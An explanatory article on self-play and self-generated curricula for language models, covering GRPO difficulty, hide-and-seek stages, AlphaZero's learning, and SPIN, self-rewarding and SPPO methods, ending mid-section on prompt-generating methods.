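# Self-play and self-generated curricula in language model training since 2024

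## What are self-play and a self-generated curriculum?

In self-play, a system trains with itself, a copy of itself or an earlier version of itself as its opponent, partner or problem-setter. A self-generated curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that the system produces as it improves, with no person fixing the order. The two often go together. For example, a chess program that practises against its own latest version meets a stronger opponent every time it improves. Game-playing programs have learned this way since the 1950s, and since 2024 researchers have applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. One question is how closely this newer work resembles the older kind, in which agents learning a game such as hide-and-seek picked up skills in distinct stages.

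### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model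 from Meta, named George W. Bush, then drifted into the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Preference fine-tuning makes the kinds of answers people prefer more probable. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), matters most for self-play. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. In RLVR, the model attempts a problem, a program called a verifier checks whether the answer is correct, and the algorithm makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The verifier may compare the answer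 with a known one, run a piece of code or pass a proof to a proof checker. People don't have to demonstrate solutions. They supply only the problem and a way to check the answer, which raises the possibility that the model could supply the problems too.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Much of the self-play work on language models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RLVR algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.) Training reinforces attempts that earn more reward than expected, which requires an estimate of the expected reward. The older standard method trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to make this estimate. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and uses the average reward of those attempts.

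Suppose a model makes eight complete attempts, called rollouts, at a problem. A correct rollout earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. If two of the eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is +0.75 for a correct rollout and −0.25 for an incorrect one. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers it for the others, in proportion to their advantages. If all eight are correct or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rollouts use computing time without changing the model.

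| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of an incorrect rollout | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.188 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0.188 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score | 0 |

The last column is the variance of the reward within the group. Let p be the solve rate, the share of rollouts that are correct. Because the reward is always 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so the average of the squared reward is also p. The variance is therefore p − p², or p(1−p). This equals ¼ − (p − ½)², which is largest when p is ½ and zero when p is 0 or 1.

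*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives other arguments for a solve rate of one half. In a group of eight attempts, four successes and four failures form 16 success-failure pairs, while one success and seven failures form only 7. A group of eight is also more likely to contain both successes and failures when the solve rate is one half. The chance is about 99%, compared with about 66% at a solve rate of one in eight. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) already discards problems that the model always or never solves, and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with problems in between.

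GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which flattens the curve without moving its peak. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the absolute advantages in a group of G rollouts then add up to 2G√(p(1−p)), so a problem with one success in eight provides 66% of the maximum. Without the division, it would provide 44%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that the division also makes the advantage of a success grow without limit as successes become rarer. A lone success among eight gets an advantage of about 2.65 instead of 0.875.

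All of this concerns the signal in a single update. Zhu and colleagues say explicitly that it does not imply a whole curriculum should hold every problem at a 50% solve rate, and the evidence from complete training runs is mixed. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained models only on mathematics problems of medium difficulty and reported gains of up to 12% over ordinary GRPO in less than half the training steps. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) compared schedules on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Staying at medium difficulty gave 64.5% test accuracy, moving on to somewhat harder problems gave 65.9%, and going harder still gave 64.1%. The differences are small and averaged over three runs. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) finds that the problems a model rarely solves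 at the start of training add the most value.

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing how much a model can learn from one update with how much it can learn in total. Bae and colleagues connect the two with a formula. For training that penalizes drift from the starting model with strength β, they put the distance between the starting model and the best reachable model at p(1−p)/2β² or more, where p is the solve rate. That expression is a good approximation only when the penalty is strong. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the exact distance is greatest at a solve rate of about 4%. A model can therefore have the most to learn in total from a hard problem, yet learn very little from each update.

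Whichever difficulty is best for training, the problems at that difficulty change as the model trains. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through one run and found that the difficulty of individual problems shifted substantially, often in both directions. A list of medium problems chosen at the start therefore goes out of date, and a person or a program has to keep replacing it.

### Self-play from checkers to Alice and Bob

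Early self-play programs played board games. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that improved partly by playing against a version of itself. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimated the likely winner from a backgammon position. It played both sides, corrected each estimate based on the positions that followed, and came close to the level of the best human players. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by studying games between people, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without human games, starting from random play and given only the rules. It found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

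These programs all used symmetric self-play, in which both sides play the same game and each tries to win. The games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain equals the other's loss. The difficulty adjusts as the player improves, without anyone choosing opponents, because a copy of the player is exactly as strong as the player. Leaving aside draws and the advantage of moving first, each side wins half the time, which is where p(1−p) peaks.

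Many useful tasks have no opposing side, however. For these, *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced a form of self-play in which one side sets tasks and the other carries them out. A single agent has two "minds", Alice and Bob. Alice moves through an environment, such as a maze with a door and a light switch, and then stops. Bob must either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, Bob's reward is −t_B and Alice's is max(0, t_B − t_A), both multiplied by a scaling constant.

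Bob therefore gains by being quick, and Alice gains by finding tasks that take him longer than they took her. Her own steps reduce her reward, which stops her from setting enormous tasks. If an episode can last 30 steps and Bob fails, the rules set t_B to 30 − t_A, so Alice earns 30 − 2t_A, which is 22 for a four-step task and 10 for a ten-step one. Her best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. Once he can do it as fast as she can, it earns her nothing and she has to find another.

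In a test of this in a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because he never saw a long journey. An Alice who learned from her rewards began with easy tasks and made them harder as training went on.

In this scheme, Alice sets a task by performing it. If Bob has to repeat her actions after a reset, the task is guaranteed to be possible. Her actions can also serve as a worked solution. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes a later form of the method in which Bob learns from Alice's route even when he fails. There is no such guarantee with language models, because a model can write a mathematics problem that has no answer, or one whose answer it does not know. Methods that apply this scheme to text therefore need another way to decide what counts as correct.

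### Why researchers want it for language models

One motive is the supply of data. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that most of the human data that could improve a strong model has already gone into training or soon will. They add that any fixed procedure for generating artificial data will fall behind a model that keeps improving, so the data has to improve with the model. Their example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

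The other motive for self-play is that it always gives a model an opponent of its own strength. Neither side wins every time, so the rewards continue to vary and the practice remains useful for training. This balance does less to ensure that the model learns the right skills, because two copies of a model share the same blind spots and neither will exploit a mistake that both fail to notice.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, takes the case against human data further than most. He thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The company plans to do this through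 reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*.

AlphaZero began with random moves, but self-play for language models usually begins with a pretrained model. In the common design that *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes, the problem-setter and the problem-solver both start as the same pretrained model. Even a method that uses no human-written problems therefore draws on what the model learned from human text.

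The methods fall into three families. In the first, a model competes with an earlier version of itself by learning to favour human-written answers over the ones that version produced. In the second, one copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, tries to answer them, as in the Alice and Bob arrangement but in text. The best-known examples are Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025. In the third, a model plays language games against a copy of itself under rules that decide who has won, a symmetric contest like those in checkers and Go.

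## What does staged skill emergence look like in game-playing agents?

A stage is a period of training in which agents develop a qualitatively new behaviour, not just a higher score. In the best-known example, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers then learned to climb into them using the ramps, and the hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach, although the researchers rewarded none of these behaviours directly.

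### The hide-and-seek experiment

Each team has one to three agents. The hiders try to stay out of the seekers' line of sight, while the seekers try to keep them in view. Agents can move, drag boxes and ramps, and lock objects in place so that the other team cannot move them. Each game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps, and the rooms, walls and number of boxes vary between episodes. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of an episode, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. Neither team earns any reward during this period.

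After that, each hider earns +1 at every step if all hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite reward. Agents also lose points for straying far outside the play area. They earn nothing for touching, moving or locking objects, so they have a reason to use them only if it helps them hide or seek. All the agents run copies of one neural network, which makes the experiment self-play even though the two teams have different aims.

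Six stages appeared:

| Stage | Who changes | New behaviour | Episodes of training so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both teams | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders | They push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | They push a ramp up to the fort and climb in | About 100 million |
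| Ramp defence | Hiders | They move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | They climb onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | They lock all the boxes before building the fort | Later still |

Box surfing works because the simulated physics lets an agent push itself along even when it is not standing on the ground. If it grabs the box beneath its feet and pushes, the box moves with it. The seekers therefore bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box and ride it to the fort.

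Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because locked ramps seemed to leave the seekers with no way in. OpenAI, which ran the experiment, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages took together, so a run stopped at 300 million episodes would have shown only four stages.

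The later stages also needed large-scale and varied training. The standard runs used batches of 64,000 short sequences of play per update, and runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. When the researchers varied the starting conditions less, fewer stages appeared. In the standard runs, a separate network estimated the expected reward using information about the whole play area. When the researchers restricted this network to what the agent could see, training got stuck at ramp use.

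Baker and colleagues then tested how well the hide-and-seek agents' skills carried over to five new tasks. Some tested memory, such as counting boxes that had moved out of sight. Others tested manipulation, such as moving boxes onto marked spots. Baker and colleagues compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had trained in the same environment but were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did better than both on three of the five tasks.

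The researchers also tested agents from successive stages. Memory improved across the stages, but manipulation scores did not track progress in the game, so reaching a later stage was poor evidence of a more general skill at handling objects. This is surprising, since the later stages are almost entirely about moving and locking objects. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network learns its skills in an entangled form that is hard to adapt to a new task.

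### Why one stage leads to another

The term "autocurricula" in the paper's title comes from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). An autocurriculum is one kind of self-generated curriculum, a sequence of challenges that arises because several learners keep adapting to one another.

One illustration is a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

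Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well one behaviour performs relative to the alternatives. When seekers learn to use ramps, a fort with a ramp nearby becomes less valuable to the hiders. The hiders still favour whatever earns the most reward, but that has changed, so they end up trying new things. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", because the learner needs no separate incentive to explore.

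Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) later measured these shifts in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. They trained agents on a smaller version of hide-and-seek, with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room with a door. The hiders' average reward per episode was about −20 while they could only run. It rose to about 30 when they learned to block the door, fell to about 25 when the seeker learned to use the ramp, and rose to about 40 when the hiders learned to put the ramp out of reach.

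The ramp changed what the seeker could do far more than it changed the score, so a reader could easily miss the new stage on a graph of reward. The fall from 30 to 25 does not mean that the hiders had become worse at hiding, since they were facing a better opponent. In self-play, a player's reward measures how well it does against its current opponent, so the reward can stay level or fall while both sides improve.

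### Two kinds of dependence

A later stage can depend on an earlier one in two ways. In strategic dependence, a skill becomes worth learning only because an opponent has learned an earlier one. Hiders gain nothing by locking the ramps until seekers start climbing them. In compositional dependence, a skill combines earlier skills. To surf on a box, a seeker must be able to climb a ramp and move a box.

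Most of the steps in hide-and-seek are strategic. Box surfing is strategic because it becomes useful only once the hiders have locked the ramps away, but it also combines skills the seekers already had.

The difference matters for anyone trying to produce a skill deliberately. If the dependence is strategic, a fixed opponent with the right behaviour supplies the same pressure as one that learns. Chen and colleagues did something close to this in a side experiment, where they trained a seeker to use the ramp to get into the room while the only hider followed a fixed policy. The seeker also had other help, because many episodes began with the ramp already beside the wall.

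If the dependence is compositional, the learner itself needs the earlier skill. A simple game from the same paper shows what happens without it. Two players play up to n rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The first player gets a reward of 1 for winning every round, and a single loss or draw ends the game with no reward for either player. When both choose at random, the first player wins all n rounds with probability 1/3ⁿ. For ten rounds that is one game in 59,049, so a learner that always starts from the first round almost never gets a reward.

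Chen and colleagues instead start the learner at the last round, where one win earns the reward. Once it has learned the value of reaching that round, it moves back one round and uses that value as the reward, so it only ever has to learn a single round of rock-paper-scissors at a time. Practice grows in proportion to n, and their bounds put it at roughly 600 moves for ten rounds. The learner could in principle master the game without this sequence, but the time required would grow exponentially. A later skill can therefore depend on an earlier one because learning it alone, though possible, would take too long for any realistic run.

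### Three tests for dependent stages

Three tests help to determine whether each new behaviour in a series depended on the one before it, since the order alone does not show this.

The novelty test requires the new behaviour to differ in kind from what came before, as when a hider starts locking ramps rather than just running faster. The order test requires the stages to appear in the same order when training is repeated from different random starting points. The removal test requires that the later skill fail to appear when researchers take away the earlier skill or the pressure it creates. This experiment has to run for at least as long as the original, because some skills can be learned without the earlier one, only more slowly.

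Hide-and-seek passes the novelty test. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring, for example, how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, so the evidence for the stages does not come only from descriptions of video.

It also passes the order test, most convincingly for the first four stages. Baker and colleagues trained with three random seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices. The first four stages also appeared in a single-room version and in one where the hiders could collect food. Chen and colleagues, whose team included one of the original authors, found the same four in their version. Their training method restarts many episodes from situations where the agents' estimates of their prospects are changing quickly or disagree. It halved the play needed without changing the order. The evidence for box surfing and surf defence comes only from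 the original, more complex game.

Nobody has fully tested whether each stage in hide-and-seek depends on the one before it, for example by stopping the hiders from moving boxes and checking whether the seekers still learn to use ramps. The closest evidence comes from agents that had the same objects but no opponents, and were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their behaviour was much less like human tool use. But that comparison removes all competitive pressure at once, so it cannot show that a particular stage needed the previous one.

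The rules of the game give a strong reason to expect that a removal test would succeed for ramp defence. Locking a ramp earns the hiders no direct reward, and it does not help them stay out of sight if seekers never climb ramps. The case is less clear for ramp use, because the full game already contains walls that the hiders did not build.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

Chess is a useful comparison because both sides have the same aim and the same moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network, which was trained without human games. At many points in training, they fed the network about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded its internal activity. They then fitted a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict a concept such as king safety from that activity.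 If the probe predicts the concept well in positions it was not fitted on, the network contains that information in an easily readable form.

McGrath and colleagues measured which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's judgement of who was winning. In a run of a million training steps, material (the value of the pieces on the board) became predictive first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Standard opening moves became common between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. One of them, moving the king's pawn two squares, went from one option among many to an established choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training.

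Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, described a similar progression without having seen these measurements. He looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it had learned what the pieces were worth. The version from 64,000 beat the one from 32,000 mainly because it evaluated attacks on the king better.

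A second training run gave very similar results for the concepts, so the general order passes the order test, though only across two runs. The details varied more. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs settled on one reply for Black with a probability of around 90%, and the other two settled on a different reply. Both are good moves. McGrath and colleagues also expect the timing of the openings to depend on how often the self-play games switch to an updated network.

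The order in which skills emerge may also depend more on AlphaZero than on chess. In recorded games before 1800, people nearly always opened with the same move, and they tried a wider range over the following centuries. AlphaZero instead started with all twenty first moves about equally likely and then narrowed them down.

Chess is a weaker example by the novelty test. Most of the concepts became easier to read from the network over tens of thousands of training steps, with no sharp point at which the network acquired them. The rapid spread of standard openings looks more like a stage.

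There was no removal test, and the probes cannot replace one because they show that information is present, not that the network uses it. Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, so a timeline of human concepts leaves out part of what it learned.

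AlphaZero plausibly had to learn what pieces are worth before it could learn why mobile pieces are better, which would be compositional dependence. But two skills can also appear in a fixed order because both depend on something else. Kramnik noticed that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics, such as winning a piece in a few moves, before long-term positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because its search gets deeper during training. As the network learns to ignore bad moves, the same amount of computation reaches further ahead, and positional play needs more depth than tactics. On this account, positional skill would come later even if it made no use of tactical skill. The order itself is not firmly established, since a test with tactical and positional openings found only a slight difference between them.

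### When strategies go round in circles

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without making progress. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". In rock-paper-scissors, rock loses to paper, paper loses to scissors, and scissors loses to rock, so a learner that trains only to beat its latest version can cycle through the three forever.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that most games people enjoy contain both progress and cycles. They picture a game's possible strategies as a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, so higher strategies generally beat lower ones. Width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles. The top is widest in the middle, where there are many mediocre strategies, and narrow at the tip, where there are only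 a few excellent ones.

They prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Suppose each player encodes its strategy in its early moves. Once both have decoded the other's message, they can win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance, and that table can contain a cycle as long as the code allows. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled, so there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible person would play these strategies, and the proof shows only that such cycles exist, not that a learner will fall into one.

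Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 game-playing programs for each of several games and simulated a simple form of training. The learner kept a population of strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. To make the test hard, the replacement was always the weakest strategy that qualified. In games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, small populations cycled, but populations above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest strategies. No population size was enough in the Disc game, an artificial game built entirely from cycles. In the Elo game, also artificial, stronger strategies always beat weaker ones, so a population of one was enough.

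This helps to explain why many self-play systems train against older versions of themselves as well as the latest one. If a system forgets how to beat an old strategy, that strategy can return and the system has to learn the same lessons again. But some forgetting does no harm. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, rediscovered several standard human sequences of moves in Go and later dropped some of them for new variations.

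Cycles also make progress harder to measure, because a new version that beats the previous one may only be the next step in the cycle. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero at 64,000 steps won 82% of its games against the 32,000-step version from tactical openings, and lost 4%. Those matches alone could not rule out a cycle. Better evidence of progress is that the values AlphaZero gave to the pieces settled close to the ones in chess books. In hide-and-seek, the best evidence is box surfing, which reuses the ramp climbing that seekers had learned about 280 million episodes earlier.

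Czarnecki and colleagues point out that a learner can also avoid much of the cycling by learning first by imitation. Self-play then starts higher up the spinning top, among fairly strong strategies, fewer of which beat one another in circles. Pretraining on human text may help language models in a similar way, although the spinning-top results come only from games with a winner and a loser.

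## What does a model learn by competing with its own earlier answers?

In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a model learns to prefer a fixed set of good answers to the ones its previous version wrote. Its answers become more like the fixed ones, and it has nothing left to learn once they match. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Later variants replace the fixed answers with a judge, or change the prompts during training.

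### How SPIN works

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and reuses the same prompts and answers. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model writes its own answer to every prompt.
2. A new version, which begins as a copy, trains to prefer the answer in the dataset (the target answer) to the one the old version wrote.
3. The new version replaces the old one and writes the answers to beat in the next round.

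In one example from the paper, the prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The target answer is that the writer has no current data, but that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The starting model replied that 55% drive and 23% use public transport, figures it had probably made up. After one round of SPIN, it replied that it had no recent statistics and described the city's transport without percentages.

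Let x be the prompt, y the target answer and y′ the old version's answer. Let p_old and p_new be the probabilities that the two versions give to an answer. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average over all prompts of

ℓ( λ log(p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)) − λ log(p_new(y′|x) / p_old(y′|x)) ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the target answer has become, and the second does the same for the old version's answer. The loss falls as the gap between them grows. The positive number λ sets how strongly the loss responds to that gap.

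Suppose the old version gives the target answer a probability of 0.02 and its own answer 0.10. These numbers are invented, and real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. With λ set to 1, the loss for two possible new versions is:

| Version | Probability of target answer | Probability of old version's answer | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
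| New version A | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| New version B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

Version A does what the method intends. Version B halves the target answer's probability but also reduces the loss, because it cuts the old answer's probability by a larger factor. Both versions still give the old answer more probability than the target. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that this was common in SPIN's second round, where the answer with the higher reward was the less probable one in nearly half of the samples.

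### Where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops only when, for every prompt, the model gives each possible answer exactly as often as the source of the target answers would. If the two distributions match, the old version already has the lowest possible loss, whatever the value of λ. If they differ, there is some λ for which another model has a lower loss. The proof assumes that the model can match the target distribution.

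When the distribution of the model's answers matches that of the target answers, every pair is equally likely to occur with the two answers swapped. A change to the model that creates a gap of 1 for one pair creates a gap of −1 for the swapped pair. The losses for the two pairs are 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.81. Leaving the model unchanged gives a loss of 0.69, and no change can bring the average below that.

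A second theorem describes how far the model moves in each round. If training finds the exact minimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to p_old × (p_data / p_old)^(1/λ), where p_data is its probability in the target distribution. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the better one has a probability of 40% in the target distribution but only 10% in the model's. With λ at 1, the model reaches 40% in a single round. With λ at 2, it reaches about 21%. With λ at 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used for most of their training, the formula gives nearly 100%, far past the target. Real training takes a limited number of small steps, so it presumably stops well before that minimum.

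The target answers therefore limit how good the model can become. If its answers became better than the targets, they would no longer match, and further training would pull the model back. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest getting past it with a target that changes during training. They describe the target answers as human, but the ones in their experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so the limit was the quality of another language model's answers.

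Chen and colleagues used the same 50,000 prompts in every round of SPIN. They compare the method to a curriculum because the model's answers become harder to tell apart from the targets, but this makes only the opponent harder and does not introduce new kinds of problems.

### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues started with a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B and ran four rounds, measuring its average score on six benchmarks in areas such as common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. Wang and colleagues later ran five rounds on a model from the same family and tested it on ten tasks, so their scores are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' scores. They also tested their own modification, T-SPIN.

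| Round | SPIN, original test (six benchmarks) | SPIN, later test (ten tasks) | T-SPIN (ten tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| 1 | 60.80 | 40.07 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 39.84 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 41.14 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 40.92 | 43.23 |
| 5 | not run | 40.62 | 43.47 |

In the original test, the gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they had cut the peak learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one. Both adjustments limit how much the model changes, so the small final gain is weak evidence that it had matched its targets.

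SPIN raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 26.76 to 38.97, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Another pass of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered the average benchmark score to 57.23, so the model learned something from the answers through SPIN that it did not learn from further imitation. Outside information still helped afterwards, as the average rose to 64.05 when Chen and colleagues trained the final model on preferences from GPT-4.

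In the later test, SPIN peaked in the third round and then declined. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking difference between the model's answers and the targets. If the two answers in a pair are identical, the gap is zero for every possible new version of the model, so good and bad updates get the same loss. This is compatible with the stopping theorem, under which leaving the model unchanged is a best choice but not necessarily the only one.

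T-SPIN adds a comparison that does not disappear. The model learns to prefer the target answer to its latest answer, and its latest answer to the one it wrote before any self-play. T-SPIN also drops the division by p_old, so the loss depends directly on how probable each answer is. The model kept improving for five rounds and finished above the 42.01 that ordinary fine-tuning scored with four times as much data. Most of the improvement came from GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where the score rose from 2.76 to 31.08. Scores on knowledge tests barely changed. T-SPIN makes improvement steadier, but its targets are still a fixed set of answers.

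### Replacing the target answer with a judge

If a judge can pick the better of two answers, the model no longer needs target answers. The judge can compare the model's own answers, and the model can learn from the winners.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model as its own judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. For each new prompt, the model then wrote four answers and scored each out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), a preference fine-tuning method whose loss has the same form as SPIN's.

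The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.94% before self-judged training to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The model also became a better judge, as its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The model improved little in mathematics and reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution.

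The judge's ability to recognise a better answer now limits how far the model can improve. A judge that improves with the model can raise this limit, but Yuan and colleagues expect the process to level off. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) helps to show why by analysing a simplified version of the process, in which the model's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training matches the scores one for one, the next model gives them about 0.69 and 0.31, whether or not the more likely answer is correct.

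A separate judge avoids this loop. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and a small preference model compares them in pairs. The new probability of an answer y is proportional to p_old(y|x) × exp(η P(y)), where P(y) is its win rate against the old version's answers and η sets the step size. In practice, training moves log(p_new/p_old) towards η(P(y) − ½). With η at 1, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons becomes about 35% more likely, and one that wins half keeps the same probability.

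Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) treats training as a game between two models, each trying to write the answer the judge prefers. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) classes SPPO as a special case of Nash learning from human feedback. Such methods can handle cyclic preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, which a single score per answer cannot represent. Wu and colleagues prove that the average of all the model's versions approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. The guarantee does not cover the latest version, which could still be cycling between strategies.

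Using a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters, SPPO raised a Mistral 7B model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by more than 11 percentage points, to 28.53%. But the equilibrium depends on the judge's preferences, so if the judge consistently prefers confident mistakes, the final model will too. In the same survey's description, the algorithm takes the judge as an input, and recent work has concentrated on using its judgments more carefully. For example, *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the strength of each preference according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

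### Changing the prompts too

SPIN and SPPO work from a fixed set of prompts. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduced eva, a method that also generates new prompts. A solver answers prompts, and a creator, or proposer, decides which ones to develop further.

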